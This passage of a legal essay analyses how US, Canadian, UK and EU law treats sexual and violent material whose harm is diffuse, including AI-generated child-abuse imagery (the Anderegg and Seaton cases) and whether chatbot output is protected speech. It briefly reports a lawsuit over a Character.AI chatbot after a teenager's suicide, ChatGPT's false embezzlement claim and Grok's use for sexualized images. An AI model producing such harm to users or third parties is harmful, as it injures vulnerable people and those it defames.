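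The Court had made an exception four years earlier, in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film, and a jury convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the state has no business telling a man what he may read or watch alone at home. Georgia had argued that obscenity might lead to sexual violence. The Court saw little evidence of that and said that the normal way to deter crime was to educate people and punish criminals. It also rejected Georgia's argument that the state needed to ban possession because intent to sell is hard to prove.

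*Stanley* is much narrower than it seems. In the 1970s the Court held that a person who may lawfully keep obscene material has no right to import it or carry it across state lines, even for personal use, and that nobody has a right to sell it to them.

### Recordings of real children

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) made sexual images of children a separate category of unprotected speech. Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop, had sold two films of this kind to an undercover officer. New York's highest court struck down the state's law because it could cover medical textbooks, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court cited the state's interest in protecting children, the continuing injury to the children in the films, the incentive that sales gave people to make more, and the negligible value of such material. It did not require the films to be obscene under the *Miller* test, because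 artistic merit does not reduce the harm to a child abused to make a film. The Court also suggested that an artist with a serious reason to show such a scene could use an adult who looked younger, or simulate it.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended this reasoning to the home. Georgia had tried to control Stanley's thoughts, whereas Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for them. The Court added that abusers seemed to use such pictures to persuade other children into sexual activity. That harm was not the main ground of the decision, and it is mediated, since it depends on what the owner of a picture later does with it.

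### The four arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if nobody used a child to make it. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the law, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Court that the law could apply to a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. The Court found that the extension was not a valid obscenity law because it ignored the *Miller* conditions. It also found that *Ferber* did not support the extension, because the *Ferber* Court had been protecting the children in the films and had itself suggested simulation as an alternative.

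The government therefore had to justify banning protected speech, and it gave four reasons. Courts still decide most cases of this kind using the Court's answers, which law.co reproduces in its text of the *Anderegg* ruling.

The government argued that abusers could show virtual images to children to persuade them that sexual activity was normal. Kennedy replied that abusers can also misuse cartoons, video games and candy, and that nobody would ban those. A state can punish an adult who gives unsuitable material to a child, but it can't keep the material from all adults because a child might see it. His reasoning implies that a narrower law would deal with grooming.

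**Encouragement of offenders.** The government also argued that the images strengthen the desires of people sexually interested in children and lead them to commit abuse. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for encouraging crime only if he intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Court held that a tendency to encourage crime was not enough. It found that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse, and would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection". The Court did not say how strong the connection would have to be or what evidence could establish it.

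**The market for real material.** The government claimed that virtual images circulate alongside real recordings and help sustain the trade in those recordings. The Court found this implausible because cheap, legal images that looked the same would drive illegal ones out of the market. In terms of the two-good model, the Court considered only people who would switch away from real recordings, not new users who might go on to seek them.

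**Difficulty of proof.** Finally, the government feared that defendants would escape conviction by claiming their pictures were computer-generated. Kennedy answered that the state can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech, and that doing so "turns the First Amendment upside down". Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result. The government had not cited any defendant who had won an acquittal this way, but he thought a narrow ban with suitable exceptions might be justified if technology ever made the existing law unenforceable.

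The Court rejected the grooming and proof arguments on principle, so better evidence would not change that result unless the Court also changed its mind about the principle. Its responses to the encouragement and market arguments depended at least partly on facts. A government with strong evidence that synthetic images lead to abuse, or that M × g exceeds N × d, could seek a different result without asking the Court to overrule itself.

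The Court did not rule on the 1996 law's separate ban on morphed images of identifiable children, because nobody had challenged it. Kennedy noted that such images affect the interests of real children and are closer to those in *Ferber*. Several appeals courts have since upheld bans on them, mainly because the pictures injure the reputation and well-being of the child whose face appears.

### Congress turns to obscenity

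Congress responded a year later with the PROTECT Act of 2003. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), written by Eddie Seaton's lawyers, quotes a Senate report that described an earlier version of the bill as working within the Court's limits. For images that look virtually the same as photographs of real children, the bill let prosecutors make their case without proving that a child existed, but a defendant could avoid conviction by showing that no real child was used. Today, someone who generated the images could point to his software and files, but someone who downloaded them may not know how they were made. The Court had warned in 2002 that requiring a defendant to prove his speech was lawful raised serious constitutional difficulties.

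The senators thought that making a wholly synthetic image was "prohibitively" expensive and would remain so for the foreseeable future. They also wrote that recordings are a by-product of child abuse. If so, the *Osborne* Court expected too much from shrinking the market, and Kennedy was wrong to think that cheap synthetic images would drive out real ones. Someone who records abuse he would have committed anyway has little reason to stop just because other people can get pictures elsewhere.

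The other part of the Act, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, if it shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists. They also don't have to prove any effect, such as normalization or demand, because obscenity law has never required it. Another provision of section 1466A covers certain images that lack serious value, whether or not they meet the other *Miller* conditions. In 2008 an Iowa federal judge held that provision unconstitutional in the case of Christopher Handley, who had ordered manga from Japan. Handley still pleaded guilty to the charges that required obscenity and received six months in prison.

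In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Dwight Whorley, who had received cartoons on a computer at a Virginia state employment office. It held that section 1466A requires no actual child and that *Stanley* did not protect him, because the offence concerned the movement of obscene material through commerce, not possession itself. The court also upheld his convictions for sending and receiving text-only emails. Judge Roger Gregory dissented on that point. The ruling matters for language models because it means a story can be obscene without a picture, though prosecutions over text alone are rare.

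The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) applied the same reasoning to three drawn images. A jury in Arkansas had convicted Seaton of receiving them and of possessing recordings of real children. Seaton argued that the Constitution barred his conviction over drawings that depict no real child. The judges answered that obscene material has no constitutional protection, whether the children in it are real or fictional. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later panels, but it follows a published 2019 ruling that upheld the section's ban on possession in general.

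On 5 March 2026, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that a crude cartoon can't be obscene when no child was involved. That argument is weak because obscenity law has never depended on whether making the work hurt anybody. Their distinction between drawings and AI images is stronger. Nobody could mistake Seaton's cartoons for photographs, so the cartoons don't waste investigators' time or help someone who owns real recordings pass them off as fake. Section 1466A treats the cartoons like photorealistic images because obscenity depends on what a picture shows, not on its effects.

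The Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), dated 27 March, gave up the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Court asked for a response. Since the Court normally requests one before taking a case, a waiver usually means that the government expects the petition to fail. The Court does not appear to have agreed to hear the case, and in August two appeals judges were still asking for its guidance on synthetic images.

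### *United States v. Anderegg*

Those judges were ruling on the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. According to the government's account in the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent a minor images that appeared to be AI-generated, and investigators traced the account to Anderegg. They say he made hundreds of images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion. The government concedes that the images in the charges do not depict an actual child and that nobody can link them to one.

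Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to someone under 16 and possessing them. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge but let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld the dismissal.

The holding is "as applied", meaning the judges decided only whether the government could punish Anderegg for what it says he did, which for this charge was keeping obscene images in his own home. They did not strike down the possession ban for everyone, so the ruling doesn't directly contradict the Eighth Circuit's 2019 decision on whether the ban was invalid on its face.

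The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's case involved interstate commerce, since his laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the interstate commerce requirement probably exists to give Congress the power to legislate, not to describe what is wrong with the conduct. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene images of adults. The judges disagreed because the ruling in *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

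The remaining question was whether the state had reasons strong enough to override *Stanley*, as it had in *Osborne*. The government made essentially the same arguments that the Supreme Court had rejected in *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002, and the panel held that it was bound by that decision. The government had one good reply, that section 1466A covers only obscene images, unlike the law in *Free Speech Coalition*. Kennedy had said that the state can't suppress lawful speech to make it easier to prosecute unlawful speech, and obscene images are not lawful speech. Anderegg's possession is lawful only if *Stanley* protects it, which was the point in dispute. The panel did not address this problem, though it admitted to "some misgivings" about applying *Free Speech Coalition*.

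The government also argued that AI-generated images may normalize sexual activity with children and so endanger real ones. The panel treated this as a restatement of the old argument about encouragement. The two arguments differ, but both depend on a link between viewing and abuse. The panel said that the Court had left the government free to show a stronger link and that the government had not tried. The panel compared the government's 2001 and 2025 briefs to show how little its case had changed.

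In a footnote, the panel called the research inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. But in 2012 it had reported that most research did not show that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. The panel also cited a 2009 study that did not establish whether fantasies encourage people to act, replay what they have already done, or share a cause with the behaviour, such as sex drive.

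These findings can fairly be called "inconclusive," but they mostly concern people caught with recordings of real children, so they provide little evidence about people who look only at synthetic images. The panel also had no expert testimony, because Peterson had dismissed the charge before trial. If the government wanted to use the opening the Supreme Court left, it would do better to present its evidence first to a trial court, where the other side could test it.

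Judge John Lee, who wrote the panel's opinion, added a concurrence that Judge Joshua Kolar joined. They asked for guidance from the Supreme Court "if an appropriate case should arise". Lee recalled Thomas's warning, and a similar one from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, that technology might make it impossible to prove that a child in a picture was real. He wrote that, according to some experts, this may already be true. He also raised an argument that the government had not made. Because developers have trained image models on data that includes real abuse images, demand for synthetic images might create demand for real ones to train on. If so, the reasoning of *Osborne* might apply. Lee said that the record did not contain enough evidence to judge this.

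The training argument would need evidence that people obtain new recordings to train models. Training a model on pictures already online would violate the privacy of the children in them without giving anyone a reason to abuse another child.

By early December 2026 there were no reports that the Seventh Circuit had reheard the case or that the government had asked the Supreme Court to review it. The ordinary deadline for a petition was 23 November, but the Court can extend it by up to 60 days. The table summarizes the law on the main kinds of material.

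| Material | Selling, sending or receiving it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of a real child's abuse | Punishable (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
| Morphed image of an identifiable child | Punishable, according to several appeals courts | Same |
| Obscene image of an invented minor | Punishable (*Whorley*, *Seaton*) | Protected in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin (*Anderegg*); unsettled elsewhere |
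| Image of an invented minor that is not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*), though the owner of a photorealistic image may have to prove that nobody used a child | Same |
| Obscene film of adults | Punishable (*Miller*) | Protected (*Stanley*) |

The right that Anderegg won may give little protection in practice. Anyone who has a digital image at home either downloaded it or made it, so prosecutors can charge him with receipt or production instead of possession. Anderegg still faces a production charge over images he made on his own laptop. The panel did not have to decide the harder question of whether *Stanley* also protects someone who generates an obscene image and shows it to nobody. In 1969 it was hard to make a film without involving other people, but a person with an image model can now make and keep a picture without it leaving his house.

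Other courts may not follow the Seventh Circuit. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports that an Ohio jury convicted Cody Prater of receiving and possessing both recordings of real children and obscene AI-generated images. The judge had refused to dismiss the charges on First Amendment grounds. Ohio is in a different circuit, and if its appeals court upheld a conviction for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, the disagreement with the Seventh Circuit would give the Supreme Court a strong reason to take up the question.

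Many commentators want the Supreme Court to revisit *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Wilder (2024), in *Virtual Vice*, urged the Court to reassess the decision. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, says that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images on this scale and that its reasons need reconsidering. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Court to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published both 2026 pieces.

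Cavedon (2026) argues that the law should instead recognize children's right to intimate privacy, so that viewing an abuse image violates the child's rights whatever its effect on the market. This would explain *Osborne* better than the market rationale does, because it covers a man who downloads an old picture for free. It also suits morphed images. Cavedon thinks it would help with AI-generated material as well, but an invented child has no privacy to violate, so the argument would have to rely on the children whose pictures trained the model or on children as a group.

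Civil-liberties groups are more worried about bans on fiction. In *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025), the Center for Online Safety and Liberty announced that it was asking a court not to let the government criminalize having "obscene" fictional content at home. FIRE, a free-speech organization, accepts that online exploitation is a real problem but warns against solving it at the expense of other liberties. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* argues that the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in September 2024, conflicts with *Stanley* even though it is limited to obscene images. The reasoning in *Anderegg* supports this objection, though the ruling doesn't bind courts in California.

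### Diffuse harm in other cases

Courts have also considered claims of diffuse harm from speech that does not involve minors. In 1984 Indianapolis passed an ordinance, based on the work of Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, against pornography that showed the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women". The Seventh Circuit struck it down in *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut* (1985), and the Supreme Court affirmed without hearing argument.

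Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's claims that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it and that this leads to lower pay, battery and rape. By this he meant that there was some evidence and that judges should defer to legislators on a disputed question of fact. But he thought the harm only showed how powerful pornography is as speech. "All of these unhappy effects depend on mental intermediation," he wrote, and so do the effects of racist speeches and television violence. The ordinance also had the city decide which view of women was correct, because it allowed explicit films that portrayed women as equals and penalized equally explicit films that did not.

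*Hudnut* and *Free Speech Coalition* reach similar results for different reasons. Kennedy found the evidence of harm too weak in *Free Speech Coalition*. Easterbrook assumed in *Hudnut* that the harm was real and still ruled against the city, much as Scanlon's 1972 principle would require. If researchers ever show that synthetic images lead some viewers to commit abuse, the government might have the stronger connection that Kennedy's reasoning requires, but a link that runs through the viewer's mind might never be enough under Easterbrook's, however well researchers measure it. The law in *Hudnut* favoured one opinion over another, though, so a judge could uphold a ban on all sexual depictions of minors without rejecting that decision.

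*United States v. Stevens* (2010) concerned a federal law against selling or possessing depictions of animal cruelty for profit. Congress had aimed it at videos of people crushing small animals, but prosecutors used it against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of dogfights. The government argued that courts should weigh the value of a type of speech against its harm to society when deciding whether to protect it. Eight justices rejected this test, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "startling and dangerous", and struck the law down because it could also cover hunting videos. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that people commit real crimes to make crush videos, just as they do to make child pornography.

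A synthetic image lacks even the connection that Alito relied on, because people can make one without hurting an animal. Congress responded to *Stevens* as it had to *Free Speech Coalition*, by passing a narrower law. The new law, passed within months, was limited to obscene crush videos.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court considered a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia applied strict scrutiny and said that the state needed to show a direct causal link, for which "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The studies found correlations with very small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. One of the researchers had admitted finding effects of about the same size from cartoons, which California did not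 restrict. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have deferred to the legislature's reading of the evidence.

*Brown* makes it very hard for a state to stop adults from using a chatbot to write violent fiction. Even the later studies that followed children over time found effects that Scalia would probably have called minuscule. The decision does not limit AI companies, which can refuse to write such fiction without proving anything.

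The same trade association lost *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), its challenge to a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. A law survives this test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

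In his majority opinion, Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny because a state may already keep such material from minors and adults have no right to avoid proving their age. He considered the burden on adults only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the dissenters, thought a law that burdens adults' protected speech because of its content should face strict scrutiny, as a similar federal law had in 2004.

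In the Heritage Foundation paper *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, Candeub (2026) reads *Paxton* as a possible sign that judges are becoming more open to controlling pornography. Candeub argues that widespread obscenity discourages marriage and leaves a society "more debased and corrupt". This is close to Devlin's view that society may use the law to protect a shared morality. Under *Paris Adult Theatre*, such reasons can already justify regulating material that is obscene under *Miller*.

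*Paxton* offers less support than Candeub hopes for laws that go beyond minors' access. The Court would not have applied the same test to a law that banned the material for adults. The majority also said that earlier cases do not stop being precedents because technology has changed, and the *Anderegg* panel quoted this when it followed *Free Speech Coalition*. Texas did not win on every claim about harm, either. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, an appeals court blocked the state's requirement that the websites display warnings that pornography is addictive and damages the brain.

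After *Paxton*, a state has a good chance of defending a law that requires an AI company to check users' ages before its model writes sexual material that is harmful to minors. A law that required age checks for violent stories would still conflict with *Brown*.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

These cases protect AI output only if courts treat the output as speech. If they don't, a legislature might need only a rational reason to ban chatbots from writing demeaning jokes, and fear of normalization would probably be enough.

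The first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to it obsessively, died by suicide in 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She found that the company had compared its chatbot to video games and other protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

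Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. The company could have raised the question again, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Treating the output as speech would not have automatically ended Garcia's case, because her son was an identifiable victim and courts have long let people sue over some harms that words cause. The question would have mattered more if Florida had banned companion chatbots because they make people lonelier in general.

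Other judges have applied free-speech rules to AI output without deciding whether it is speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host was a public figure and could not show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The Supreme Court created that requirement in 1964 to protect newspapers.

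In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. He treated a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice as its creator's speech. The case is easier than *Garcia* because a person wrote the parody and chose to publish it.

*Anderegg* is closer to ordinary chatbot use, since one man allegedly generated the images with a model he ran at home. The Seventh Circuit applied *Stanley*'s right to receive information and ideas "regardless of their social worth" and never considered whether a machine had expressed any ideas. Another court could follow Conway and ask that question first. It would then have to explain why a man may keep an obscene film at home but has no right to read an ordinary story written by a model.

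## Laws in other countries that accept diffuse harm as a ground

American judges usually start by asking which category the speech belongs to. Canadian and European courts instead use a method called proportionality. They accept that nearly all expression, including pornography, has some protection, and then ask whether the state has a good enough reason to limit it.

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on rights if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada turned this into a test with four parts:

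1. The law has an aim important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. It has a rational connection to that aim.
3. It restricts the right as little as reasonably possible.
4. Its benefits outweigh the damage it does to the right.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the UK, works similarly. A limit on expression must have a basis in law, be "necessary in a democratic society" and pursue a listed aim, such as preventing crime or protecting health, morals or the rights of others. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a publisher's conviction over a book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. The Court reasoned that European countries have no common view of morals, so each government should have some room to decide for itself, which the Court calls the "margin of appreciation".

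A government can therefore win with weaker evidence than it would need in the United States. Strict scrutiny demands strong proof even for speech that seems to have little value, but a court weighing proportionality can ask for less in such cases. If judges give almost no weight to what a refused user loses, they can accept a law that turns away five million people for each serious harm it prevents. The Convention also lets a state appeal to morals directly, as Devlin did, whereas an American legislature can do so only for material that is already unprotected. As Godfrey-Smith feared, though, much then depends on who does the weighing.

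### Canada

Donald Butler sold and rented hard-core videos from a shop in Winnipeg. Prosecutors charged him under a law that treats a publication as obscene if its dominant characteristic is the "undue exploitation of sex". In *R v Butler* (1992), Justice John Sopinka wrote for the Supreme Court that Parliament could not justify this law merely by disapproving of the material. It could justify the law as a way to prevent harm, meaning that the material predisposes people to act antisocially, for example by leading men to mistreat women. He divided pornography into three kinds:

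- Explicit sex with violence is almost always obscene.
- Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanizing is obscene if the risk of harm is substantial.
- Other explicit sex is generally legal, unless the producers used children.

Sopinka conceded that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to establish, but held that Parliament was entitled to act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm". He thought it reasonable to presume that exposure to images changes attitudes and beliefs, and so did not ask the government to prove the first steps of the normalization argument. Judge Easterbrook had accepted much the same claim in *Hudnut* and still struck down the Indianapolis ordinance. Sopinka found the law proportionate partly because it applied to making or distributing the material and not to watching it at home.

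The ruling had effects that its feminist supporters hadn't wanted. Customs officers spent years seizing books on their way to Little Sister's, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver. In 2000 the Supreme Court found that they had discriminated against the shop, but kept the *Butler* test. Five years later, in *R v Labaye*, a case about a swingers' club in Montreal, the Court said that judges can't assume that sexual images cause antisocial behaviour, and that a prosecutor who relies on future harm has to show a significant risk of it. So a reasoned apprehension of harm may be enough for Parliament to pass a law, but not to convict a particular defendant of indecency.

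*R v Sharpe* (2001) concerned a ban on possessing child pornography. Police had seized photographs of boys and a collection of stories from John Robin Sharpe, and two lower courts had ruled the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court restored it. The court also interpreted "person" in the definition to include imaginary people, so the offence can cover a drawing of an invented child.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that Canada's Parliament didn't need scientific proof, only a reasoned apprehension of harm. Some studies before the trial judge suggested that the material makes offenders more likely to abuse children, and others that it serves as a substitute, so he could not say that the net effect was harmful. McLachlin replied that disagreement among scientists did not defeat the government's case, because courts can't demand more precise proof than the subject allows. The unresolved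 question was whether M × g exceeds N × d.

Her strongest ground, the abuse of children to make the material, does not apply to imaginary children. The ban reaches them on the weaker grounds, such as the claim that the material distorts viewers' beliefs or helps abusers groom victims. The majority thought that this went too far in two situations and read exceptions into the law. York University's *The Sharpe decision on possession and distribution of child pornography* gives their wording:

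- **Self-created expressive material.** This is "any written material or visual representation created by the accused alone", provided that the accused alone holds it, exclusively for his or her own personal use.
- **Private recordings of lawful sexual activity.** This is any visual recording that the accused made or that depicts the accused, provided that it shows no unlawful sexual activity and the accused holds it exclusively for private use.

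The exceptions also protect people from a charge of making the material, unless they share it. Three of the nine judges would have upheld the ban without any exceptions.

The first exception covers a teenager's confidential diary. It would also cover a drawing that a man made for his own arousal, although the Court didn't think such drawings were harmless. Criminal Law Notebook, a Canadian legal reference site, quotes a 2022 Saskatchewan ruling, *R v Fisher*, in which the court explained that this material may still encourage distorted beliefs and fuel fantasies, but that its expressive value outweighs the harm. Courts that weigh proportionality can therefore protect expression they believe is harmful, as well as restrict expression whose harm nobody has proved.

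It is unclear how the first exception applies to a picture from an image model. A prosecutor could argue that the user did not create the picture alone, because the developers of the model and the people whose pictures were used to train it also contributed. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may keep a copy, and then the user does not hold the picture alone.

At a second trial in 2002, a judge convicted Sharpe over the photographs and acquitted him over the stories. In 2005 Parliament widened the definition of illegal writing and replaced the defence of artistic merit. A defendant can now rely on a legitimate purpose, such as art, only if the work poses no "undue risk of harm" to minors. Whether a novelist can legally publish a work may therefore depend on an estimate of p.

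### United Kingdom

Since 1994, British law has treated indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, which are computer-made images that look like photographs, in the same way as indecent photographs of children. Generating a realistic sexual image of an invented minor is therefore an offence even if nobody else ever sees it.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 extended the law to drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs. Section 62 makes it a crime to possess such an image if it is pornographic, is grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and shows a child in one of several listed sexual ways. The child may be imaginary, and the maximum sentence is three years. When the government consulted on this in 2007, it said it knew of no research into whether such images led people to abuse children. It relied on the opinion of police and children's charities that the images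 reinforced abusers' feelings.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies this approach to pornography with adult performers. The table summarizes three of its offences, based on the UK government's text of the Act.

| Section | What the image portrays | Maximum for possession | Maximum for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | One person strangling or suffocating another | 2 years | 5 years |
| 106 | Penetrative sex between people who are, or pretend to be, close relatives; step- and foster relatives count only if one is, or pretends to be, under 18 | 2 years | 5 years |
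| 107 | Sexual activity in which at least one person is, or pretends to be, under 16 | 3 years | 5 years |

In each case the image must be pornographic, explicit and realistic, and a reasonable person must think that the people in it are real. Sections 106 and 107 do not cover a pretence that is fanciful. Films that the British Board of Film Classification has approved are exempt, but a scene extracted from one for sexual arousal is not. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution in England and Wales.

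Defendants have several defences, which they must prove. One is that they had a legitimate reason for having or publishing the image. Another is that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received an image without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People who took part in the act may keep the recording and share it with the other participants if nobody suffered serious harm. Under sections 106 and 107, the relationship or the child's age must also have been pretended.

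The offences took effect in England and Wales on 6 November 2026. UK government guidance told people to delete any such images before that date. A year earlier, ministers had said in the Home Office's human rights memorandum on the strangulation offence, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), that it would be disproportionate to make people search their files for old images.

Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords in December 2025 that the strangulation could be acted, posed or AI-generated (*Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). A realistic picture of two invented adults therefore counts, but a written story or an obvious cartoon does not. Oddly, the participation defence lets a man keep a film in which he really strangles a consenting partner, if she suffers no serious harm, but not an AI image made without strangling anyone, because he did not take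 part in any act. The Home Office justified the defence by saying that its aim was to limit the spread of such material in the mainstream. The same reasoning would excuse an AI image that its maker shows to nobody.

Ministers relied mainly on the argument that pornography normalizes strangulation. In the 2025 memorandum, the Home Office said there was clear evidence that pornography shapes young people's expectations of sex, and that the evidence "suggests" it is normalizing strangulation and may encourage imitation. It cited a Strasbourg judgment that accepted limits on publications capable of encouraging young people to smoke. The comparison is limited because researchers have measured the harm from smoking far better than the effect of watching strangulation.

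The government acknowledged that its case for section 107 was weaker. In a later Home Office memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), it argued that portrayals of sex with a child could glorify abuse, might stop children from recognizing abuse and could lead viewers to CSAM. On whether such pornography leads directly to contact offences, it wrote that there was "limited evidence, but it is possible". It therefore relied on the protection of morals, an area where the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion. Baroness Bertin, whose review had proposed the strangulation ban, was more confident. She told the Lords that the link between online violence and offline harm was "undeniable", citing a survey figure similar to the one she had given MPs.

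The government also argued that it was banning only portrayals of acts that would be illegal in real life. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Debates between Baroness Levitt and Baroness Bertin*, Levitt at first opposed covering step-relatives because sex between adult step-relatives is lawful. Bertin won the vote by one, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *New government measures on violent porn*, and the final Act covers step-relatives only where one appears to be under 18. But the principle does not explain section 104, because Levitt accepted that much strangulation pornography shows no unlawful act. She gave this as a reason for the lower maximum penalty for possession. Another minister, Alex Davies-Jones, gave a justification that does not depend on evidence about viewers. *Strangulation in pornography to be made illegal* quotes her as saying that the ban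 would "send a clear signal to men and boys that misogyny will not be tolerated".

Opponents mostly objected on grounds of liberty. A November 2025 commentary in Reason accused the government of wanting to control what women can "look at, create, and do with their bodies". The Law Gazette published a complaint about a wider legal backlash against consensual sexual freedom. Davies-Jones answered that the new rules were not meant to criminalize harmless preferences, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site summarizing a Guardian report.

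Publishers may still withdraw more than the law requires. *UK porn site will revoke access to 17 fetish categories* (Wells, 2026) lists face-sitting and hand-over-mouth scenes among the categories that one site decided to block. The site's caution is understandable, because under the government's guidance suffocation could include covering someone's mouth and nose. The three offences are also "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must take active steps to keep the material away from British users.

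Section 99 of the same Act bans making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images of real people, with a maximum sentence of three years. The argument for this ban is much simpler because the victims are identifiable, so ministers did not have to argue that viewers would change. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers responsible for the bill, explained in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence covers every such tool, even if some customers use it with consent. Including those tools does rely on a judgment about risk, though the risk is plain. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) dates the offence from 29 June 2026. It adds that since February it has been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker shows it to nobody.

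Parliament aimed section 99 at suppliers, whereas sections 104, 106 and 107 also punish possession. Levitt said a ban on possessing nudification tools would be unworkable because many people use them through a website without downloading anything.

### European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, deals with diffuse harm without banning any new content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. The risks include the spread of illegal content, but also actual or foreseeable negative effects on:

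- fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being

A company has to consider how probable and how severe each risk is, take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce it, and pay for an independent audit. These duties apply even if nobody has identified a victim or shown that a particular post did damage. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches these duties up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

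The standard of proof is low, but the burden on each user is also low, since the company can change its recommendation system or default settings instead of deleting posts. This suits harms that appear only across many outputs, such as an image generator hardly ever drawing a female surgeon. Critics worry that "civic discourse" is so vague that companies will suppress lawful opinions to be safe, and a user whose posts reach fewer people may never find out why. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children.

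The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but its list of banned practices did not include sexual deepfakes. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI systems that produce CSAM or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use. For adults, the ban therefore requires an identifiable victim, and the EU has no equivalent of section 104.

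A 2011 directive already includes realistic images of children who do not exist in its definition of child pornography. But it lets each country decide whether to punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it solely for private use, as long as there is no risk that it will spread and no pornographic material showing a real child was used to make it. An image from a model trained on abuse pictures might fail the last condition, even if the user had never seen those pictures.

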